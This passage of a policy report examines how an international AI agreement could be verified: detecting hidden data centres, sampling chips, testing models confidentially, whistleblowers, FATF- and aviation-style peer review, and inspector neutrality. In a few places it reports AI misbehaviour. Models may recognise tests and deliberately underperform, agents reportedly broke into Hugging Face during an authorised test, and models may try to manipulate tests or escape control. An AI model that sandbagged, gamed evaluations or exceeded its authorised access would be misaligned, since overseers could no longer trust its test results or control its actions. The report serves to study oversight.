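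All of this assumes that the owner has not tried to hide the site. If the owner has, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. One possible hiding place is the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that the Landsat-8 satellite's thermal camera has a resolution of only 100 metres and is often blocked by cloud, and that water would disperse the heat before it reached the surface. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite with a sharper camera, works in a different part of the infrared and does not solve the problem. Investigators would have a better chance of finding the site during construction, because both ordinary and radar satellites can detect ships and building work.

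Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should concentrate on tracking chips and treat the search for secret buildings as a supplement. This seems right, given how badly the search works below 10 MW.

### Checking for a large training run

After inspectors locate the chips, they need to find out what the chips have been used for, which they cannot do from outside the building.

One way to verify a developer's record of a training run is to repeat part of the run. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector could take one saved copy, feed in the data that the developer says came next, run the declared code, and check whether the result matches the next copy. Small numerical differences are normal, but a large one would suggest that the record was false.

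Inspectors could repeat only a fraction of the computation, since re-running even 1% of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run would take 1,000 chips about a month. Ansari classes these methods as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype, and Baker and colleagues list tests for faked code and data among the unsolved research problems.

Repeating declared work cannot reveal work the developer left out, so Shavit wanted snapshots from the chips. Suppose a country has a million declared chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a 90-day training run. If inspectors choose 100 snapshots at random from that period, each has a 3.2% chance of coming from the secret run. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.968<sup>100</sup>, or about 96%. The developer would then have to explain weights that matched no declared model. Sampling therefore works well even when a secret run uses a small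 share of the chips, provided nobody has tampered with the firmware.

Another method is compute accounting, which compares the work inspectors have verified with what the chips could have done. Power meters and other sensors help inspectors make the estimate, but their errors add up, as they did with plutonium. If the estimate for a million chips over 90 days is off by 5%, the error is 4.5 million chip-days, more than enough to hide a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At a single site with 100,000 chips, a 5% error over the same period is only 450,000 chip-days, so inspectors would notice a run of that size.

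Inspectors could also monitor the cables. Chips in a training run constantly exchange data, and a network tap can copy that traffic so inspectors can compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would capture the traffic for later checking. With this approach, neither side has to trust the other's chips. A finished chip is extremely hard to examine, but two governments could build a simple network device together, or each take a few apart.

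A cheaper method is to recognise training by its pattern of power use and network traffic. Software has done this with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, as Ansari notes, but the data came from users who were not trying to fool it. At that accuracy, the software would still mislabel about 500 jobs a month in a data centre that ran 10,000. A state could also disguise training by adding useless calculations or pauses, and nobody has systematically tested how well the software would work against this.

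Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about making large training runs impractical. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them. The slow connections would carry a chatbot's answers but not the huge volume of updates chips exchange in training. This would need only small changes to existing equipment. But researchers are learning to train models with much less communication between chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and he doubts that anyone knows what limit on connection speed would stop a frontier run without stopping legitimate science.

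If every other method failed, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the dependable last resort. It is also by far the most expensive method, because companies would lose the use of chips that serve ordinary customers.

### Inspecting a model without taking it away

Inspectors would need access to a model's weights both to re-run its training and to test the finished model. The weights can be a company's most valuable secret, so the company would regard an inspector who could copy them as a spy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a way around this problem that combines cryptography with a physical facility.

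While the developer's chips are working, the system produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the weights, data and code. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, but any change to the weights would produce a different string. The inspectors keep the string. Later the developer encrypts the weights and sends them to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together. Computers there recalculate the string. If it matches, the inspectors know they have the genuine model and can run their tests on it. Only the result leaves the building, without the developer seeing the test questions or the inspectors seeing the weights.

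The test result can be as short as "pass" or "fail", so it reveals very little. The developer would still want to be sure the inspectors' program was not secretly copying anything. Each side would examine the code in advance, or they would agree on limits to what a test could do with the weights.

Parts of this system exist. Some AI chips offer confidential computing, a feature that runs an approved program on encrypted data and keeps the data hidden even from the machine's owner. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology group. Baker and colleagues also expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. Intel's earlier version had a series of serious flaws. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the versions on AI chips did not yet work across many chips at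 once, as a frontier training run would require. A company and a friendly government can accept these weaknesses, but the United States and China probably could not, because each would assume that the other's best hackers were trying to get in.

No one has built the neutral data centre. Countries would have to negotiate its location separately, since the host country could seize it.

Even a perfect building would not solve the problem of what to test. If a model helps a tester design a dangerous virus, the inspectors know it has that ability. If it doesn't, the testers may have asked badly, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, as the UN Panel warned. A test that finds no danger is therefore much weaker evidence than one that does, but most governments would want to prove that their models were safe. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article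 on the website of Tsinghua University's security-studies centre, Dong adds that countries would still argue about where to place the red lines and where the test data came from.

### What a company does with its own model

Testing a company's public products would not reveal how it uses its models internally. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was using its agents internally. A company might similarly use an unreleased model to write the code for its successor or to run experiments with little supervision.

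In principle, monitors could record every use of an AI model. That would require inspectors to know about every copy, so the weights would have to stay inside data centres with very strong security. The system would also have to process huge numbers of private prompts. Small uses are the hardest to find. A secret training run needs tens of thousands of chips, but a few people using a finished model need far fewer, and their use could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

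People can notice things that sensors miss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested embedding independent evaluators in AI companies. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) say these evaluators would have access to internal models, logs, processes and communications, so that they could assess safety practices and investigate incidents. Such an evaluator might have asked in June why OpenAI's agents were behaving strangely. Companies would find a foreign evaluator much harder to accept, and a secret military laboratory would be unlikely to have one at all.

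Whistleblower programmes are easier to set up. Baker and colleagues describe them as ready to implement, and they could cover every claim in the table above. Whether they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. If 100 employees know, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 63% chance that someone will. If only ten know, the chance is 10%. This calculation assumes that the employees decide independently, but a government could silence all of them at once by threatening their families.

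Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower schemes and interviews are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues would not rely on them alone, but like that they can start quickly and work alongside hardware checks. This last position makes the most sense. Whistleblowing is most likely to work on a large training project, because so many people have to take part, and hardware checks can add to that number by forcing anyone who cheats to recruit people who know how to fool the checks.

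Some proposed rules could be verified by almost none of these methods. In September 2026, two members of a long-running US-Chinese dialogue, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published recommendations on military AI. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang wanted to ban AI that could independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and Sisson wanted only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on those systems. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

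Counting chips would not show whether a country was keeping those promises, because the relevant software could run on a few computers inside a government's most secret buildings. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and say they would be only slightly more so after five more years of work. Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, which would need no inspectors because each side would know whether the other answered. Chinese officials did not answer when the United States called during the February 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon in American airspace.

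### How soon the tools could be ready

Estimates of readiness depend on the verification method. According to Harack and colleagues, rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable now but could be after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They think governments might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new features inside the chips would take several years. Scher and Thiergart expect engineers could design and test one device, a secure processor that companies could add to existing chips, in less than two years. But they say the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research first.

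Ansari cites a longer timetable for meters built into chips. Leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. If the work had started when his paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would be in wide use between late 2031 and early 2034. He worries that by then chip manufacturing may have spread to too many countries and companies for governments to insist on the meters.

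These estimates are partly for different things. A prototype in a few months is believable, but a device that two hostile governments trust across millions of chips would probably take longer. The work under way supports the slower estimates. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an August 2026 article by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with re-running work on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team is trying to defeat those methods and will publish the failures as well as the successes. Both projects are useful, but they are much smaller than a frontier training run, which needs tens of thousands of chips. They are also a poor guide to how fast the work could go with serious government funding, since no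 government has yet funded it on the scale that Harack and colleagues had in mind.

David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. This fits what the specialists say about the last resort. Better tools matter even if a crude treaty could work without them, because governments are less likely to sign an agreement that means losing most of their AI industry.

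Chinese and Western researchers have at least begun to describe the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) explains how the two countries could turn broad aims into concrete claims that each could check. It groups the methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says that the two governments and their companies would have to help test them. The Chinese government would be reluctant to accept a method developed by American engineers alone, however good, so joint research may save time later even if it is slower at first.

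### One training run, method by method

The limits of each method are easier to see with a specific case. Take the earlier example of a developer with an undeclared run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the declaration limit. The chips again reach 40% of a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

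The developer could use about 32,000 chips for 90 days instead of 50,000 for 60. At 1.4 kW per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, the site would need about 45 MW, one-twentieth of the power of the largest AI site that Epoch AI listed in September 2026.

The developer could instead split the work equally among ten sites, or wait until better algorithms let it train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation.

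| Method | One site: 32,000 chips, 45 MW | Ten sites: 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW each | Algorithms ten times better: 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Misses the run if the chips come from the untraced million | The same | The same, and the developer needs fewer chips |
| Satellites | Probably find the site unless the developer disguises it | Probably miss all ten | Probably miss it |
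| Electricity records | Show one large, steady load | Show ten loads like those of ordinary factories | Show one such load |
| Monitors on declared chips | Catch the run if it uses those chips | Catch it if all ten sites have monitors | See it, but it may be within the limit |
| Whistleblowers | Possible | More likely, since more people are involved | Less likely |

In the first case, counting chips would not be enough, because the million untraced chips could supply about 30 such runs. Satellites would have a good chance of finding the building, since 45 MW is well above the level below which they start to miss sites. However, 32,000 chips is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide. If the building were found, inspectors would still need to get inside. If the developer used declared chips with working monitors, inspectors would have a very good chance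 of detecting the run without satellites.

Splitting the run across sites hides it from satellites, but monitors have other ways to detect it. The developer still has to obtain 32,000 chips and connect the sites, which slows training and creates traffic that someone might notice. How much it slows training is uncertain, because the start-ups that have trained across continents worked with models much smaller than those at the frontier. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that the losses will be small and that inspectors will have to cover small data centres too. A plan that assumed larger losses would depend on researchers not improving a technique that many companies want for commercial reasons.

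Better algorithms are the more serious problem. After a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the developer can train the same model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which does not exceed the limit, so it no longer has to hide the run. If governments lowered the limit tenfold to match, inspectors would have to find 4.5 MW sites instead of 45 MW ones. A developer that split this smaller run among ten sites would need only 320 chips and 450 kW at each, and the sites would be hard to distinguish from supermarkets with large refrigerators from the outside.

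### The trouble with a compute limit

People who draft agreements disagree widely about where the limit should be. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four would ban training above a set level, which ranges from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The lowest is in a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent the premature development of superintelligence. The treaty would also require monitoring of training above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and of any group of more than about 16 H100 chips. These two thresholds are roughly consistent, since 16 such chips could do roughly 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 90 days. But thresholds this low would bring many university laboratories under international monitoring, and a hidden group of 16 chips would be almost impossible to find from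 outside.

A higher limit is easier to police but misses more. Developers can also get around any limit on training by fine-tuning an existing model, training a small model to imitate a large one, or letting a finished model use more computation on each answer. Ansari lists these among the known loopholes. Each moves some of the computation outside the training runs that the rule covers.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could indefinitely prevent people from reaching a given level of capability. They see verification as a way to monitor frontier AI, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This aim is more modest than permanently stopping dangerous AI, but the evidence on chips and algorithms gives little support for anything more ambitious. If preparations took longer than expected, governments could slow the spread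 by limiting chip production, but this would seriously harm everyone who uses chips for something else.

Many safety rules apply when a company releases a model, yet a model can be stolen, be misused by employees or escape control months earlier. Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule could require tests at regular intervals of training compute. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a test after every 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would give inspectors ten chances to spot a dangerous ability, the first after nine days. But the Hugging Face attack began during a test, so inspectors would need to run theirs in a facility with no route to the internet.

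## Judging governments instead of companies: the finance and aviation model

Foreign inspectors need access to the laboratory to test a model during training. An international body could avoid the need for access by leaving companies to their national regulators and judging the regulators instead. It would set standards, review whether each state's laws and authorities meet them, and publish the results. The body could not punish a state that failed, but banks, airlines and trading partners might do less business there. Governments have used this kind of peer review in finance and aviation for decades.

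Wagman (2026) argues in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* that financial oversight is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. States developed nuclear weapons at identifiable facilities, while private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. Shlomit Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the rules against money laundering, so she knows the model well and may be inclined to favour it.

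### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at a summit in Paris in July 1989 because they were alarmed by the drug trade. They did so with a short paragraph in the summit declaration and no treaty, as Trager (2026) notes in a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December. The FATF began with 16 members: the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries. It now has 40, including every major financial centre, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. Countries outside the FATF take part through regional groups, according to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force*.

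In 1990 the FATF published 40 recommendations, including calls for governments to make money laundering a crime and for banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, it added eight on terrorist financing, and later a ninth, according to FATF's *20 years*. The recommendations become law only when a country's parliament or regulators adopt them.

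Officials from other countries then carry out a mutual evaluation. They read the laws, visit for about two weeks, and interview police, prosecutors, regulators and bankers. They give one set of marks for the laws and another for results, such as convictions and confiscated money. FATF members discuss the report and adopt it by consensus.

A country with serious failings can go on the grey list. It agrees to an action plan with deadlines and leaves the list after evaluators visit and confirm the reforms. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the list on 30 October. The black list is for the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to make extra checks on business with Myanmar. The US Treasury passes each update on to American banks, as Newsroom America's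 *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports.

Grey-listing does not by itself oblige American banks to make extra checks on every customer with links to the country, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*. Many banks leave anyway because they expect to lose money by staying. Suppose a New York bank earns $100,000 a year from handling dollar payments for a small foreign bank. After the listing, it spends another $60,000 a year on checks. If it also sees a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 billion fine, the expected cost of fines is $100,000 a year. The bank would then lose an average of $60,000 a year on the account, so it closes the account.

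Businesses in the listed country then find it harder to borrow and to pay suppliers. They press their government to pass the laws the FATF wants, according to an account on the website of EPFL, a Swiss university.

### What listing changes, and whom it hurts

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cuts the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were also more likely than others to bring their laws on terrorist financing up to the FATF's standard. Besides changing its laws, Pakistan convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism while it was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. Saeed founded the militant group that India blames for the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

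Results have lagged behind laws, however. A 2022 FATF review found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% ten years earlier. But 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed scored only low or moderate for how well banks and other businesses kept dirty money out of the system. A government can quickly copy a model law, but training investigators and convincing bankers that someone will check their compliance takes much longer.

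The poorest countries do worst in FATF assessments. Giles Thomson, the FATF's president, said in October that 84% of the assessed outcomes in the least developed countries had the lowest rating, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. When banks withdraw from these countries, migrants find it harder to send money home and charities find it harder to pay their staff. The FATF has warned banks not to disrupt such payments in Myanmar, but a bank can avoid the risk of a fine by closing an account, even though this harms the customer. RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* adds that some countries lack the means to do what the FATF now asks of them. In October, almost four decades after it began, the FATF agreed to introduce tailored assessments for such countries.

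### Aviation: safety ratings and landing rights

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national regulators. Its auditors examine a country's aviation laws and how its regulator licenses pilots and deals with safety problems. ICAO then publishes how far the country meets ICAO standards, but leaves the national regulator to inspect airlines.

Other countries decide the consequences when a country fails to meet ICAO standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a country meets them. If the country fails, the FAA can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO standards, and the European Union has a similar rule.

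In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's air safety rating. Mexican airlines kept their existing American routes but could not add new ones, while their American competitors could. Mexico rewrote its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. Aviation officials have an advantage over bank regulators because their penalty falls mainly on the airlines whose safety is in doubt, while a grey-listing also hurts shopkeepers and migrants who have nothing to do with money laundering.

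### Trager's version for AI

Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, wants to do the same for AI. The 2023 paper, which he wrote with 11 co-authors from universities, think tanks and Microsoft, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell them AI chips.

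States that impose trade penalties usually lose business themselves, so each is tempted to leave enforcement to others. The paper suggests making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. Under its proposal, only domestic regulators would deal with laboratories, which lowers the risk that a foreign inspector will steal a model. Countries too poor to monitor their own companies could ask the organisation to do it for them, which might have helped some of the FATF's weakest members.

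The 2026 article is more specific about what the standards could require. States might have to ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and make companies accept outside testing. They might also have to ensure that AI develops its own successors only under strict supervision and that people can stop the process. Members could refuse to supply states that failed to meet the standards. The goods Trager names are lithography machines from the Netherlands, optics from Germany, memory from South Korea, and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan. States that passed would get access to advanced models, computing power and trade deals, according to a summary of the article by the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

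| | Finance | Aviation | Trager's AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers examine | Laws, and how well the authorities apply them | Laws, and the national regulator's work | Laws, plus data from compute providers and developers |
| Who imposes the cost | Banks, and the regulators they fear | Other countries' aviation regulators | Member states |
| What a failing state loses | Cheap and easy banking | New routes, or all access | Chips, cloud services, models and export markets |

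Trager thinks governments could build this body within months. The FATF's early history supports him on the first steps, since it published its recommendations less than a year after the summit that created it. But it did not publish its first blacklist until 2000, 11 years after its founding. Progress on cryptocurrency, another fast-moving technology, has also been slow. The FATF extended its standards to crypto companies in 2019, and Wagman says more than 120 countries have adopted them. In October 2026, members still saw a need to "significantly accelerate" effective implementation of those standards, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*. An AI body could avoid some of this delay by learning from the FATF's methods, but a founding declaration and a first set of standards are the most anyone should expect within months.

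### Two plans for middle powers

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits for AI. Carney used to chair the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009, also without a treaty. The board coordinates financial rules that national regulators then apply. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site that draws on interviews by *The Wall Street Journal*, describes Carney's proposal as part of a wider effort by Western leaders, including those of Norway, Finland and France. The site adds that the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards mostly buy AI instead of developing it, and that many analysts expect little from a standards body without American and Chinese support.

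Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr see the buyers' position as a strength. In a Project Syndicate essay summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members should set common conditions for access to their markets. AI companies would have to let testers examine models before release and accept independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on a plan before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

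Their plan puts the pressure directly on companies. OpenAI could therefore pass the tests and sell in India even if the US government refused to take part. Under Trager's plan, by contrast, a careful company could lose its customers because its government failed to pass a law.

### Would suppliers refuse the United States or China?

Banks obey the FATF largely because they fear American regulators and need access to dollars. The United States helped found the FATF and has used its power over the dollar to enforce the rules on others. Nobody has tried to use the system against the United States, so the FATF's success is little evidence of whether an AI body could be used against it.

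The chip supply chain gives other countries some leverage in theory, since American companies cannot make their best chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. But American customers provided about 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, and Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source built in San Diego, so Washington could stop ASML's production in retaliation. American companies also have a head start in compute that a boycott would take years to erode.

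Washington is also pressuring the same suppliers. Japan and South Korea belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain. Prothom Alo's *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন* cites a Reuters report that the State Department was preparing to push partners in the initiative to choose a side in the AI competition. These governments seem very unlikely to cut off the United States over a missing safety law.

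Suppliers would refuse China more readily, but the threat has lost much of its force because some already do. The Netherlands, for example, has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines there. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei within a year of the United States tightening its chip controls. Those chips were well behind the best, so the controls slowed China down, but they also gave it a reason to build its own industry.

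China might also gain little by passing. The United States restricts chip sales to China mainly because it fears Chinese military and economic power, and a certificate for good AI safety laws would not remove that fear. If China passed and still could not buy the chips, it would have little reason to keep meeting the standards.

Trager expects both countries to join, especially if their trading partners do, because membership would make their technology easier to sell abroad. He thinks the body would be worth creating even without them, since their companies would still need customers and supplies in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf.

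The argument about customers is stronger than the one about supplies. Suppose an American developer earns $100 billion a year, $30 billion of it in countries that require testing. If the tests and the delay cost it $1 billion, it will accept the tests. If the same countries told it to stop training larger models while its rivals continued, it might give up the $30 billion to keep up with them. Countries can therefore use market access to get developers to accept safety tests, but probably not to make them slow down.

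Buyers also need the product. The US government could respond to foreign rules by withholding models from the countries that wrote them, as it withheld Anthropic's best model from everyone in June. Those countries would have a stronger position if they could get good models elsewhere. At present the alternatives are mostly Chinese, so the middle powers would need China's developers to accept the tests too.

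A trade penalty would work best against a third country, such as one that offered huge data centres and no AI law to developers trying to escape rules at home. Such a country would need imported chips and have no comparable way to retaliate. Closing these havens would be useful, since otherwise every new law in one country would encourage developers to move to another.

### From a law to a laboratory

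Trager says reviewers could check whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents by reading its laws and executive orders, without visiting California. That would show whether the duty exists, but not whether OpenAI obeys it. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) identify this as a common way for certification to fail, where an organisation gets the certificate without doing in practice what the certificate stands for.

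American self-regulation would be a difficult first case for reviewers. In the September accord with the White House, which Donald Trump called morally binding, AI companies promised to set up internal controls and work with outside auditors. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* reports that the companies are to hire the auditors by the end of the year and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are keeping to the accord. If reviewers looked only for laws, they would fail the United States even if the auditors did excellent work, but if they accepted promises, they would have to pass any country whose companies had signed a similar document.

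Aviation shows how much a review of regulators can miss. ICAO had rated American oversight well above the world average, but the FAA let Boeing do much of the certification work on its own 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later, after most other regulators. AI regulators may rely on developers even more, because developers employ most of the people who understand the technology.

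Trager proposes learning more about the companies through compute providers, which rent out chips and servers. The providers would look for violations and report them, as banks report suspicious payments. If every member state required this, no provider would lose customers to a less strict competitor. The reports could eventually contribute to a global register of compute.

Such reports would catch some violations. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it would notice 50,000 of them running for 60 days. But some cloud providers have a stake in the AI developers they would report on, while a bank usually has none in its customers. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. Microsoft rents computing power to OpenAI and Amazon rents it to Anthropic, and each owns part of its customer. Providers would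 also struggle to spot misbehaviour that uses little compute. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an authorised test, and a bill for that test would have looked normal.

Reviewers could close part of the gap by assessing results as well as laws, as the FATF does. They could ask a national regulator how many incident reports it received, which unreleased models its staff tested, and what a company changed afterwards. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests. If the signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards, developers would have to slow or pause certain work. A regulator that could not supply these figures would fail the review, whatever its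 country's laws required.

This model would not cover military AI. The 2023 paper excludes systems that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services, on the grounds that civilian rules are easier to agree on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also left out defence, because governments often do not publish those rules and researchers cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. Trager concedes that the body he proposes could not stop secret state programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections. It would therefore complement an inspectorate rather than replace one.

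### Keeping the list impartial

The three countries on the FATF's black list have few powerful allies. Members suspended Russia in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, but they have never put it on the black list or the grey list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. This may have been the impartial choice, because the lists concern controls on dirty money, not wars. But members negotiate in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they applied the criteria or protected a large economy.

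The United States has also stayed off the lists. In 2016 evaluators gave it the lowest mark on four of the 40 recommendations, including one on finding out who owns a company. But it scored well for catching criminals, so its absence from the lists does not prove favouritism. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to disclose their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October and plans to publish it in December. The report will show how FATF reviewers treat a powerful member that has reversed a reform.

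An AI list would face this problem from the first day, because the two states that matter most, the United States and China, are also the hardest to punish. Trager proposes giving both permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, without exempting either from the standards. That might persuade them to join, but consensus would let each block a finding against itself. They could also trade favours, with Washington overlooking a weak Chinese regulator in return for the same treatment.

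A better rule would separate the score from the penalty. Reviewers would publish every country's marks without asking the members' permission, and a country below a fixed mark would go on the list unless the members, excluding that country, voted to keep it off. The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms, in which case the body could require them only to accept published marks and let each member decide whether to restrict trade with them. Other governments, insurers and customers would at least have an independent judgement to act on.

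## Neutrality and mandate

An independent judgement on the United States or China would be useful only if other governments believed the judges were neutral. People who call for a neutral AI body may mean any of four things, and a body can have one kind of neutrality without the others.

| Kind of neutrality | What it means | How a body could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Staff take no instructions from any government | An inspector reports to an intelligence service at home |
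| Balance | Members come from all sides | Nearly all the experts come from rich countries |
| Impartial method | The same evidence would lead to the same finding about any country | Reviewers excuse an ally for what they condemn in a rival |
| Acceptance | The governments under review treat the findings as fair | A government rejects every finding against it |

These aims can conflict. A committee of five Americans and five Chinese would be balanced, but if all ten answered to their governments, they would probably fail to agree on anything important. Ten Swiss engineers might be independent and impartial, but the American and Chinese governments might still refuse to let them in. Acceptance by governments is a poor guide to a body's quality, because a government that has broken a rule has a reason to reject a correct finding.

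### Iraq: inspectors on loan

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM its experts, often from defence laboratories, and paid their salaries. In an interview held by the UN library, a former UNSCOM official recalled that governments also supplied the cash, helicopters and laboratory equipment. Inspectors had orders not to take instructions from their governments while on a mission.

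UNSCOM wanted to know how Iraq's security services were hiding weapons, so it asked the United States for equipment to intercept their coded radio messages. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, American officials said they had given UNSCOM's leaders the messages about weapons and kept the rest. The messages they kept reportedly helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. In a Boston Globe article that the Global Policy Forum reposted, the American inspector Scott Ritter claimed that UNSCOM had not received a single briefing on the material before he resigned in August 1998.

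The United States ran a second operation, which it hid from UNSCOM. Gellman (1999) revealed in *The Washington Post* that American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in UN inspection teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, explains that technicians hid antennas in the system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad. The antennas picked up Iraqi commanders' messages to their units, and those messages had nothing to do with UNSCOM's job.

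In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), American officials said that any intelligence was a by-product of the inspections. They also argued that UN resolutions had asked governments to help UNSCOM, and that Iraq was to blame for using the same units to guard its weapons and its president. This is a reasonable defence of the radio operation, but it does not excuse the hidden antennas, because UNSCOM neither approved the antenna operation nor benefited from it.

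Iraq had obstructed inspectors long before these reports, but allegations of spying gave it an excuse to expel them. In March 1999 a United Nations panel recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever possible and find independent funding. It also said that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors, and that inspectors should leave political comment to the Security Council. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees. According to de Messieres, some Council members still wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced inspectors out, which would have made UNMOVIC less competent.

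UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections in 111 days and found no undeclared weapons of mass destruction. The Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* notes that an American-led survey team later had relatively free access for more than six times as long and could not overturn UNMOVIC's conclusions. UNMOVIC had fixed most of UNSCOM's faults and got the facts right, but the accusers, the United States and Britain, invaded before it finished. An AI body would similarly need to be accepted by the country making an accusation as well as the one facing it.

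### Douma: a dissent that leaked

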